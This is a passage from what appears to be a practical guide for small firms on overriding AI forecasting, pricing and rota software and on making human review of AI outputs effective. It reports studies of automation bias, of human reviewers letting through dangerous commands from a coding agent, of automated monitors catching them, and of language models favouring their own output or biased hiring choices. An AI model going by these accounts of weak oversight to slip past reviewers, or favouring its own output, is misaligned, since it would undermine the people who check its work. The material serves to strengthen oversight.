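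In three experiments on predicting demand, summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue*, Balakrishnan and co-authors found that people tend to take the same weighted average of their own estimate and the software's every time, whether or not they have extra information. Suppose the software forecasts 100 customers for Thursday, and a café owner expects 60 because she knows the street will be closed. If she always splits the difference, she plans for 80 and makes too little use of what she knows. On an ordinary Thursday, when 60 is only a feeling, planning for 80 gives that feeling too much weight. Telling people which inputs the software used reduced the problem, because it helped them judge whether they knew anything extra.

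The owner can easily ask the supplier for a list of everything the forecast uses and keep it next to the screen. If the list includes the weather, rain on Friday is no reason to change Friday's forecast.

### Pricing at Zara and Zalando

At Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, managers overrode pricing software partly because they were pursuing a different goal. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied seven clearance sales there in *Believing in Analytics*. A pilot of the software in 2008 had raised clearance revenue by almost 6%, but after the full launch in 2010 managers ignored its recommended price cuts too often. The software was designed to maximize revenue over the whole sale, while the managers were used to watching how fast the stock sold. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week needed to clear the stock made a manager 2.3% more likely to deviate, and each extra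 price to set made it 6.8% more likely.

Managers who deviated from the algorithm's recommendations more often earned less revenue, according to IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023). This is a correlation, and managers with difficult stock may have had more reason to deviate. Zara then changed what managers saw on screen. Showing them the revenue measure had no significant effect by itself. Once Zara added a reference point that made the figure easier to interpret, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%.

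The café owner could easily have the same problem. If her rota builder minimises the wage bill but she cares more about short queues, she will want to change nearly every busy shift. It would be better to change the software's target once, perhaps from one employee per 50 customers to one per 40.

Zalando, an online fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers, uses software to set most of its prices, but managers can replace them with bigger discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments at the company, which employed three of the four researchers. The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and blocked only the overrides that a company formula predicted would do badly. Profits rose significantly, and the overrides with the worst predicted results did worst.

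The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override. Revenue fell, and profit didn't change significantly. Overrides that the formula predicted would do well had raised profits, so blocking them all prevented mistakes but also excluded managers' useful knowledge. The managers followed fashion closely and could spot a trend before it appeared in the sales data. But they also set the same discount for a product in every country, whereas the software could set a different one in each.

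Zalando's formula compared the profit margins expected from the manager's price and from the software's. A large disagreement doesn't always mean the manager is wrong. In simulations for the aluminium wholesaler, leaving the cases with large disagreements to the salesperson raised profits. A small firm should review a decision when the manager and the software disagree widely, but it should base the outcome on the manager's reason.

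### Forecasts of demand

Uncertainty alone is also a poor reason to step in. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) compared fully automated forecasts with two arrangements in which people took part. It covered about 1,888 products that a multinational consumer goods company supplied to one of China's largest online retailers. Both companies had annual revenue of at least tens of billions of dollars. The study matched products by turnover, price, category and market segment, which gives weaker evidence than random assignment because matched products may still differ in unrecorded ways.

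People helped most with long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help with short-range forecasts when uncertainty was high. This seems to conflict with the stocking study in FM magazine, where managers' judgement was more valuable for products with volatile demand. But the studies involved different decisions, and demand can be volatile for different reasons. When garages order a part at random, a manager can't predict the next jump in sales any better than the software. If sales jump whenever one big customer places an order, a manager who has just had a call from that customer can predict the next jump better than the software.

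A manager may also overreact after the software makes a bad mistake. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching to AI forecasts. Managers reacted more strongly to an AI system's errors than to a traditional model's, but they made smaller changes to the AI system's forecasts as it improved. The researchers advise managers to adjust a forecast only when they know about a special event that the system doesn't, such as a supplier's strike.

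### Overrides and wrong inputs in staff scheduling

The research closest to the café's rota comes from supermarkets. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2024) studied a grocery chain with over 500 stores and asked whether head office should let store managers override an AI tool that forecast demand and scheduled staff. Their Harvard Business School working paper, *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*, analyses five years of the chain's records. In his doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon (2024) describes this work as a study of how managers can increase labour productivity by overriding the tool.

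That description implies that at least some scheduling overrides help, but it doesn't show how many do or how large the gain is. The evidence also comes from ordinary company records, so it is less conclusive than the car-parts experiments. A manager who often overrides the schedule may run a better store for other reasons, such as a more experienced team.

Amazon's warehouse managers kept overriding a staffing system and found loopholes to add staff hours when it would have left their own area short, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which summarises a Business Insider report. They complained that the system missed urgent work and didn't account for employees' different strengths. Amazon said these accounts came from only a few managers, but it reportedly plans to restrict overrides. An owner who runs the whole firm has less reason to hoard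 staff for one area, and she probably knows each employee better than a warehouse manager does.

Many overrides may only correct wrong information. *AI Powered Analytics*, a blog post by the scheduling software company Indeavor, cites a Harvard write-up of 99 million shifts, in which managers manually changed the AI-generated schedule for 84%. Indeavor, which sells software to fix inaccurate inputs, blames them for the changes. The write-up may refer to a 2025 working paper by Kwon, Moreno and Raman on input inaccuracy in algorithmic scheduling, which *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* lists among its references. The 84% figure doesn't show whether the changes improved the schedules. But if it is roughly right, the software at that company was saving managers much less work than it should have.

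One wrong input can spoil many outputs. If the repair company's coordinator works around the 45-minute boiler rule by moving the next visit by hand after each boiler job, she spends five hours a week on 100 jobs at three minutes each. Changing the rule to 70 minutes takes one minute and fixes every later job, although the software will then fit fewer visits into a day, and the owner may object to that.

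An owner could put the following on a short list of inputs to check before each rota:

- days off, sickness and changes in availability;
- qualifications, including any that have expired;
- how long common jobs really take;
- opening hours and public holidays;
- unusual days in last year's sales, such as a festival or a power cut.

### Editing single shifts and setting rules in advance

A manager can also improve a rota by changing the rules behind it. *Doing Well by Doing Good* reports the best experimental evidence, a randomised trial in 28 stores of the American clothing chain Gap around San Francisco and Chicago, which ran for nine months from November 2015. It aimed to make schedules more consistent and predictable, and to give staff adequate hours and more control. Productivity rose by 5.1%, as sales increased by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%. Drawing on interviews and shift records,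 the researchers attribute the gain to staff working harder and to fewer obstacles to working the planned hours.

The Gap trial didn't test AI. It also introduced several practices together, so an owner can't tell which one to copy first, and Gap paid for part of the research. Still, the trial shows that a manager who keeps adjusting shifts to follow demand may be giving up something valuable.

Last-minute changes are common in small firms. *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work* (Farkas, 2025) used records of nearly a million employees at thousands of small American shops, cafés and restaurants. Employees typically worked over an hour a week more or less than their schedules had shown the day before. The difference was 4% to 35% larger on rainy days, depending on the measure. Employees who worked fewer hours than scheduled, or whose hours varied a lot, were more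 likely to leave. The study covers firms much closer in size to the café than Gap is, though it isn't about overriding AI.

Shift records from much larger firms show a similar pattern, with many exceptions. *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn* (Gallino and Apaolaza, 2026) analysed 280 million shifts worked by 1.3 million people at 20 American retail chains. It used a statistical method to select, from 166 measures of scheduling, the few that best predicted who left. Chains that gave two or three weeks' notice of shifts lost around 5% of their staff a month, compared with 7% to 8% at those that gave less than a week. Chains that gave long notice and approved most requests for changes had almost half the turnover of less flexible ones.

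But the chain with the lowest turnover approved only two-thirds of requests, and at two chains scheduling had almost no connection with turnover. Short rests, long runs of working days and unstable start times best predicted whether part-time and newer staff would leave, while fairness and consistency were stronger predictors for full-time and longer-serving staff. These predictions come from past records, so they don't prove that giving more notice would keep people. A well-run chain might publish its rotas early but keep its staff because it pays better.

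A firm with nine staff can't repeat this analysis, because two resignations in a year could have many causes. But its owner can ask each person what they dislike about the rota, which a chain with thousands of employees can't easily do.

Suppose she sends a waiter home two hours early on a rainy day and saves €24. Gallino and Apaolaza quote widely cited estimates that replacing a front-line worker costs 50% to 200% of annual wages. For a waiter who earns €12,000 a year, even the lowest figure is €6,000, which she would save only by sending someone home early 250 times. That figure is probably too high for a café that can hire a replacement in a week, and few people resign over one short shift. But the saving is small enough that an owner who does this every time it rains should worry about losing staff.

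Fixed rules also have drawbacks. Kwon argues in a dissertation that inconsistent schedules can increase lateness and absence, but may also help managers match staff to demand, and that flexibility may be a key driver of productivity. A sensible compromise is to set rules for regular events and make individual edits only for exceptions. Once the rota is published, the owner would change it only if someone is absent, a shift would be unsafe or unlawful, or the employee agrees.

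### A routine for making changes

These findings suggest a four-step routine. Nobody seems to have tested all of it together in a small firm.

1. Correct the inputs, then run the software again. Many of the apparent mistakes should disappear.
2. Change what remains only for a specific fact that the software doesn't have. "It will be busy" isn't enough, but "a coach party of 40 rang this morning" is.
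3. Record the reason at the time. A manager who waits until the end of the month will remember the changes that worked.
4. Compare the results once a month, including those of changes that the manager considered but didn't make.

The second step doesn't apply to an unlawful or dangerous output, which the manager should always change. It also doesn't apply to a dismissal or a large cut in someone's hours, where the manager has to make her own decision.

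### One week's rota at the café

The nine-person café is open Monday to Saturday and needs one staff member for every 40 expected customers, rounded up. The owner prepares each rota two weeks ahead. All the figures are invented.

The first draft of the schedule has 21 shifts. The owner compares the inputs with her diary and messages and finds three errors. She forgot to enter a waiter's request for Saturday off. A barista has finished her training, but the software still lists her as a trainee. Wednesday's forecast of 170 customers is too high because a street festival fell on that day last year. The owner enters the request, updates the barista's skills and excludes the festival from the sales history. Wednesday's forecast drops to 100, so the day needs three people instead of five, and the new draft has 19 shifts.

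She is still tempted to make four changes.

| Day | Software's proposal | Change she considers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Three staff for 105 customers | Add a fourth, because last Monday was frantic | No. The forecast already uses last Monday's sales |
| Tuesday | A new waiter works with a student | Replace the student with an experienced waiter | Yes. It is the new waiter's first day, and the software doesn't know who is good at training |
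| Thursday | Three staff for 100 customers | Lower the forecast to 60, which needs two staff | Yes. The council is closing the street |
| Saturday | The software picks four staff by availability | Give one shift to a waiter who often complains about missing the tips | No. She asks who else wants more Saturdays and sets up a rotation |

Lowering Thursday's forecast would cost an employee eight hours' pay, so the owner offers that person the same hours on Friday to do the stocktake, which somebody had to do anyway. The café still pays for 19 shifts, but one of them is now more useful. She publishes the rota with twelve days' notice.

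On the Wednesday, a waitress rings at seven because her child is ill. The owner asks who can come in, changes that one shift by hand and writes down why. She doesn't run the software again because a new rota might move people who have already made plans.

Her log for the week contains three changes and two ideas she rejected. Each entry gives the date, the software's proposal, her change and the reason, and she adds the result later. Most entries need only one line. When the reason is medical, she writes only "absent", because other people can read the log and it shouldn't include details of a child's illness.

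### Comparing the results each month

Forecasts are the easiest part of the log to compare, because the owner can see how close the software's forecast and her own were to the actual number of customers. On Thursday, the software forecast 100 customers and she forecast 60, and 66 came. On Monday, she would have planned for about 130, but 104 came, and the software's forecast was almost exactly right.

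She should group the entries by reason. Suppose that in one month she was closer than the software on five of the six days when she knew about a special event, and on three of the ten days when she only had a feeling. One month is too little to show that she does better on event days, because someone no better than the software would be closer on at least five of six days about 11% of the time. If she has been closer on 15 of 18 event days after three months, luck is an unlikely explanation, because someone no better than the software would do at least that well only about 0.4% of the time.

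Kesavan and colleagues found that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily raise profits, and the café's staffing rule shows one way this can happen. The rule calls for three staff whether the forecast is 85 customers or 115, so correcting one to the other doesn't change the number of staff. The owner should focus mainly on the days when her change altered the number of people at work, and note whether customers had to queue or staff had nothing to do.

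Changes to who works together are harder to judge. If the new waiter has a good first day, nobody knows how he would have managed with the student. When the owner is unsure whether to make a harmless change, she could toss a coin, make the change only on heads, and after a few months compare how things went with and without the changes. This is a small version of the car-parts experiment. She shouldn't do it with changes that involve absences, safety or anyone's pay.

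When a manager keeps making changes for the same reason, that reason should be added to the software. If a restaurant owner sees in the log that she了moved three new waiters in a row onto shifts with an experienced colleague, she can add a rule that pairs new waiters with experienced ones automatically.

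## Why reviewers miss errors, and which kinds of review help

People who review a computer's output often notice very few of its mistakes. Automation bias, or accepting outputs too readily, explains some of the misses. In other cases the reviewer looks carefully but lacks a fact, runs out of time or has no power to change the result. Each cause needs a different remedy, and some popular remedies have done badly in experiments.

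### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a repair company's dispatch software assigns a technician without a gas qualification to a boiler repair. To stop the visit, the coordinator has to know who holds the qualification and be able to recognise the job as gas work. She also needs time to check the assignment before the van leaves, authority to change it, and a reason to care whether it is right. If any of these is missing, the visit will probably go ahead.

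Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reduce these needs to four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that the reviewer can really change the outcome, which she can't do with a broken stop button;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation and about what she could do;
- self-control, meaning that she can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive;
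- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. They also argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. If nobody told the coordinator who was qualified for gas work, then on this account she isn't responsible for Thursday's mistake, and the owner would be wrong to blame her.

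Lack of time can undermine several conditions for effective oversight at once. A coordinator with five seconds per job can't learn enough about each job, and if the software locks the schedule at midnight, she also can't change the schedule after that.

The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues turns the conditions into practical questions. Is the information available? Does the reviewer notice it and interpret it correctly? Can she act, and is the action feasible? At the repair company, a list of qualifications in the owner's drawer isn't available to the coordinator, and she may not notice it if it's on her screen in tiny grey type. If the only other gas technician is on holiday, she may have no better option than ringing the customer to postpone.

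Like the framework, the paper by Sterz and colleagues is theoretical, so the conditions are best used to find out why a check is failing. The condition that is easiest to overlook is that reviewers need a reason to care. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. An owner sets such a target by praising the coordinator for clearing the board by nine o'clock. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, suggests making the work more motivating, so that reviewers see their contribution as meaningful.

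### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Some of the best evidence on automation bias in office work comes from hiring. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes reviewers less careful. He hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each read 44 job applications and chose whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew who was good at maths.

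Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters one of three AI tools or none, and told them how accurate their tool was. These approximate results cover the last 32 applications:

| Tool | Recruiters' correct decisions | How often they followed it | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | Not applicable | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| Almost perfect | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

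Recruiters with the 75% tool clearly took more time and accepted its recommendations less often than those with the 85% tool. The evidence is weak for the study's best-known claim, that they also made better decisions. The gap on the yes-or-no decision is one percentage point, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The gap is only borderline significant on a ten-point score that also counts the recruiters' confidence.

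The study uses a simple model to explain why a better tool could still lead to worse decisions. A correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, and checking the tool's answer by working out the right one herself takes effort equivalent to C. Her expected gain is the probability that the tool is right if she accepts its answer, and 1 − C if she checks. She therefore checks only when the chance of an error is greater than C.

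Suppose C is 0.05. If the tool is 90% likely to be right in each case, she checks everything and makes no mistakes. If it is 96% likely to be right, she checks nothing, and 4% of her decisions are wrong. In the model, anyone who makes an effort finds the right answer, which is a generous assumption. But the model shows that a reviewer can let errors through without being lazy or foolish, because checking takes more effort than it is worth to her. This is a problem for the firm if an error harms it much more than it harms her.

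Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, gives good reasons not to buy a worse tool to keep the reviewer alert. The recruiters would have scored more than ten points higher if they had simply followed the 85% tool. Collins also points out that recruiters were told the better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". This wording, and not just the accuracy figures, may have changed how carefully they worked. Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one, but the coordinator has a stronger case for staying involved because she has extra information.

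### Reviewers and discriminatory advice

A much larger experiment tested whether reviewers correct an unfair tool. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, 88% of them from companies with more than 50 employees. Most of the researchers are from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

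Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. About a third decided alone. Another third received advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans, and the rest from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

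The warning did not prevent the harm. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Participants who decided alone favoured women, but those who used the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gap between genders but not the gap between nationalities, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

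Yet these professionals often didn't follow the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. So an owner who sees the coordinator frequently override the software can't assume that it doesn't influence her. She may be rejecting good advice on some jobs and being swayed by bad advice on others.

A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and co-authors (2024) found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. Walter (2023) argued in a policy brief that organisations should use people as monitors only where someone has shown that they prevent harm.

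HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants repeatedly chose three people to interview from five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. According to *BiasLab* (2026), participants chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates without AI, but with a biased AI they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

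### When errors become rare

People who approve an AI agent's actions one by one have some of the lowest catch rates. Claude Code, an agent that writes software, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

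Anthropic sells the agent and wanted to replace these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. A busy coordinator might approve 50 assignments at the start of her day.

In real use, people approve 97% of such requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because the coordinator would also approve 97% of assignments if she found all 12 mistakes in 400 and rejected nothing else. It is more revealing that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people seem to think more carefully when asked to judge a whole piece of work than when asked for a stream of small permissions. The café owner might therefore do better to review the week's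 rota as one plan than to approve 19 shifts separately.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

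That may be a sensible way to supervise, but the figures don't show whether it catches more errors. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. Programmers can also usually see the results within minutes and undo them, which makes their job much easier than that of a manager watching a phone assistant make bookings.

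As the dispatch software improves, the coordinator's checks find fewer errors for the same effort. Suppose wrong assignments fall from 12 a week to one. A full check would still take her ten hours and cost £350, but it would find one mistake at most. She could then reasonably turn her attention elsewhere, and Sterz and colleagues describe how long periods without trouble can produce "learned carelessness". The owner then has even more reason to limit her checks to flagged and dangerous jobs.

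The coordinator may also lose the skill to judge assignments. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI practise less and get less feedback, and they cite a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies as evidence that this can happen even in safety-critical work. Assigning ten jobs by hand each month before looking at the software's answers would take her half an hour. This seems likely to keep her in practice, although only common sense supports it.

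### Remedies for a firm with one reviewer

Many proposed remedies assume a team of reviewers. A firm with one reviewer can adapt most of them, but the evidence for them varies in strength, and several of the tests involved very different kinds of work.

Reviewers are less influenced by an AI's answer if they decide before seeing it. Sterz and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people think about a case for a while partly countered the AI's influence, though people liked the system less. Reviewers who decide first may also reject good advice. In the aluminium wholesaler's pricing experiment, salespeople entered their own prices first and then mostly ignored good recommendations, although the experiment didn't test whether entering their prices first caused this. Working out all 400 assignments first would take the coordinator 20 hours a week, at a cost of £700, which would defeat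 the purpose of the software. The coordinator could instead write down how many staff each day needs before opening a rota, which takes a minute.

Explanations have a poor record of helping people find errors. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but the generic AI still influenced them. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cecil and co-authors, which found that explanations didn't reduce the harm from incorrect advice in a personnel selection task.

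Forecasts may be an exception. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, gave online workers real Walmart sales data and three versions of a forecasting tool. One version broke each forecast down into its trend, weekly and yearly patterns, and special events. People who saw this breakdown made fewer harmful changes than those who saw only the forecast, but people who could also edit its parts made the worst changes. The café owner can safely look at such a breakdown, but when the council closes a street she should change Thursday's total, not the weekly pattern. If the supplier already provides explanations, the main drawback is the time it takes to read them. Ten seconds on each of 400 jobs comes to more than an hour a week.

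The evidence for checklists is stronger in hospitals than in offices. In 2009 Haynes and co-authors reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a safety checklist. Five years later, Urbach and co-authors found no significant fall in deaths after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists. Both studies compared results before and after, so other changes may have affected the results, but the contrast suggests that how people use a checklist matters more than having one. A firm's owner can write a checklist in an hour. It should contain only things that a person has to look up outside the software, because the software can check the rest.

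A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers miss different errors. If each catches 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 9% get past both, or about one of the week's 12 errors. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka and co-authors, found that two-person crews in a flight simulation were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation failed to report, and to follow the automation when it was wrong.

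When two people review the same decision, each may also leave the responsibility to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring process with two overseers. A small firm should therefore give the second person a separate question and different facts. At the repair company, a senior technician could spend ten minutes a week checking only whether the technicians assigned to unusual jobs can do them. At £35 an hour, this would cost about £300 a year.

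In interviews, the professionals in Italy and Germany asked for feedback on past errors, saying they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which training people on a system's errors helped them find similar ones later. The experiment in The Parliament Magazine suggests that practice without such training may not be enough. At the University of Washington, bias fell by a modest 13% when participants first took a test meant to reveal unconscious bias.

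The repair company's owner already compares a sample of jobs with the technicians' job sheets. He could spend five minutes every Friday showing the coordinator the mistakes she missed, at a cost of about £6 for their combined time. He should describe each mistake as a pattern to look for, such as "two distant visits with the same start time", because she can't act on a general warning to be careful.

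Rotation is meant to deal with tiredness and habit. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that long runs of approvals are harmful, but the experiment didn't test changing the reviewer. Teaching a second person to review assignments might take four hours of both people's time, costing £280, and that person would need regular practice. A firm with one reviewer could rotate the work instead, which is cheaper. The coordinator could check 20 flagged jobs, answer the phone for a while, and then check another 20, starting with a different kind of job each day.

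Personal accountability has some experimental support. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, which used another flight simulation, Skitka and co-authors found that people made fewer errors of automation bias when they were answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both studies date from 2000, so neither involved modern AI.

Accountability can backfire if only overrides need a justification. Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a bad output through to avoid the report. Pressure to look diligent can also backfire. Feddersen notes that adjusting a forecast can signal that a manager has reviewed it, and such an adjustment may make the forecast worse. The café's log avoids both problems if the owner also records changes she decided against, because disagreeing is then no more work than agreeing.

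### A second AI as the reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, compared with 13.6% for people. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the automated reviewer would have blocked in that test, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, the gap is too large for an owner to dismiss automated review.

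The testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer let through, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The cases that were hard for the AI were apparently hard for people too. Adding human review to the automated review raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

An AI reviewer that reads the same staff list and settings as the rota builder will miss the same errors, such as a day off that nobody entered or a wrong length for a boiler service. The reviewer is more useful when it can also check the rota against other records, such as job sheets or the original messages from staff. The owner should leave medical details out of what the reviewer receives.

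Two AI systems may also share a preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), an experiment with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, found that language models tend to favour text that resembles their own output. A model that reviews a rota or staff appraisal written by the same model may therefore approve it too readily. Using another supplier's model as the reviewer should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. In earlier research that *BiasLab* cites, language models screening résumés favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases. If two suppliers' models have the same bias, their agreement is weak evidence that a decision is fair.

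An owner also shouldn't ask a chatbot whether AI can work without a human reviewer. *BiasLab* found that the models it tested uniformly preferred AI-assisted hiring, and advises organisations not to rely on a model's opinion when deciding whether to adopt one.

A small firm could reasonably use a second AI to look for contradictions in routine outputs, such as overlapping visits or a message that conflicts with the rota. The coordinator would then spend her time on facts that neither system has. For a dismissal or a large cut in hours, review by an AI doesn't count as meaningful human involvement under UK law.

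### A five-minute review of a weekly rota

This script is for the manager of a firm about the size of the café. It fits the remedies that have some evidence behind them into the time such a manager might have. Nobody has yet shown how many errors the whole script catches.

| Time | What the manager does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Reads the last three mistakes that got past her | Some support from training on system errors, which Sterz and colleagues cite; untested on rotas |
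| 1 minute | Writes down how many staff each day needs, before opening the draft | Some support from making people think first; untested on rotas |
| 1 minute | Looks in her messages and diary for days off, sickness and expired qualifications that nobody has entered | Untested; mixed results for checklists in surgery |
| 1 minute | Opens the draft and finds the reason for any day where its number differs from hers | Untested |
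| 1 minute | Compares each person's hours with last week's, and sets aside any large cut for a proper decision | Untested as a way to find errors; the law may require the decision |
| 30 seconds | Signs the rota and writes one line about a change she made or considered | Accountability reduced automation bias in a flight simulation; the one-line note is untested |

If the owner had used the script on the café's first draft, she would have found the waiter's forgotten request for Saturday off when she looked through her messages. She would also have written down three staff for Wednesday before seeing five in the draft, and checking the difference would have led her to last year's street festival as the reason. She might still have missed that the software listed a barista as a trainee, because she had no message to remind her.

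Finding a problem takes five minutes, but fixing it may take longer. The owner should do the review when she is fresh, not after a long run of other approvals. Five minutes allows about 16 seconds for each of the café's 19 shifts. It would allow less than one second for each of the repair company's 400 assignments, so the coordinator there still needs the rules and flags that narrow them down to 80.

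## Escalating problems, stopping the system and covering absences

A check only helps if someone can act on the result. Escalation means passing a case to a named person because the system or a member of staff should not settle it alone. At a small firm, that person may be driving, ill or asleep, so the owner has to decide in advance what the software does until somebody answers.

Most of the evidence on this comes from published incidents. These show how oversight fails but not how often, because nobody counts the firms where the same arrangement causes no trouble.

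### A patient who couldn't reach a receptionist

GP surgeries in England are independent businesses, and some use an AI receptionist called Emma to answer the phone. Emma asks callers what they need and sends a written request to the staff, who decide what happens next.

*AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026), drawing on BBC reporting, describes a 71-year-old woman who tried five times to book an appointment at a South Yorkshire surgery after a stroke. The stroke had left her speech fragmented, and she could hold the phone with only one hand. According to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*, the surgery's AI receptionist, Emma, couldn't understand her and asked her not to use the speakerphone, which she needed. The woman moved to another surgery, and the first one later withdrew the system.

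A receptionist could probably have booked her in within minutes, but she couldn't reach one through Emma. Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, says callers can ask for a member of staff at any time, but that is little use to a caller whose speech the system can't understand. A firm therefore needs at least one trigger for transferring calls to staff that doesn't depend on the system understanding the caller, such as pressing zero, two failed attempts to understand an answer, or a third call from the same number in a day.

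Many such problems come from settings that the surgery can change, according to Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a patient watchdog's report on surgeries across South Yorkshire. Each surgery decides how many times a caller must ask for a person, and which words transfer the call at once. It can also keep a list of phone numbers whose calls always go straight to a receptionist. Hardly any patients knew about this list, and some surgeries accepted requests to join it only by email or online form.

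Healthwatch Doncaster acknowledges that people mostly get in touch when something has gone wrong, so its report can't show what share of calls fail. The surgeries' own figures can't show it either, because the system can record a failed call as answered, as it did when a patient in serious pain hung up in tears.

Making it easy to reach a person can also leave staff with too many calls. At another practice, patients learned how to force Emma to transfer them, and the phone queues came back, according to the technology journalist Cellan-Jones. The practice gave up on the system. Suppose the repair company's assistant takes 100 calls a day, and each transferred call takes the coordinator four minutes. If ten callers ask for a person, she spends 40 minutes on the phone, but if 50 do, she spends three hours and 20 minutes.

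A firm also has to keep other ways to reach it open. At one surgery, patients who couldn't use Emma queued at the door before eight and took the same-day appointments, which angered the people waiting on the phone. The surgery then stopped taking same-day bookings in person, the one option that had worked for those patients. It has since turned Emma off.

### The parts of an escalation path

An escalation path needs a trigger, a recipient, enough information for a decision, a deadline and a default for when nobody answers. The repair company's path might look like this, with invented limits:

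| Trigger | Who receives it | Information sent | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caller smells gas | The gas emergency service, then the coordinator | Address, phone number, the caller's own words | Immediately | The assistant gives the emergency number and books nothing |
| A caller asks for a person, or the assistant fails to understand two answers | Coordinator, then owner | Phone number, recording, what the assistant understood | Five minutes in office hours, otherwise 9 a.m. | The assistant takes a number and gives a time for the return call |
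| No qualified technician is free for a boiler job | Coordinator, then senior technician | Job, customer, missing qualification, who could swap | 5 p.m. the day before | The job stays unassigned, and the customer gets a text saying so |
| An agent wants to spend over its limit | Owner | Supplier, price, reason, cheaper options | End of the day | No payment |
| The software changes more than ten bookings in an hour | Coordinator, then owner | List of changes, with the old times | 15 minutes | The software stops changing bookings and only takes messages |

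Flags chosen for ordinary checking can supply some of the triggers, but the trigger in the last row needs a count across many bookings because each change might look reasonable by itself.

The message should go to one person, with a named backup, because people who share an inbox can each assume that somebody else is dealing with it. It also has to contain enough information for a decision, since the recipient may be reading it on a phone during a repair. If it said only "Booking error, please review", the senior technician would have to go back to his van to find a laptop.

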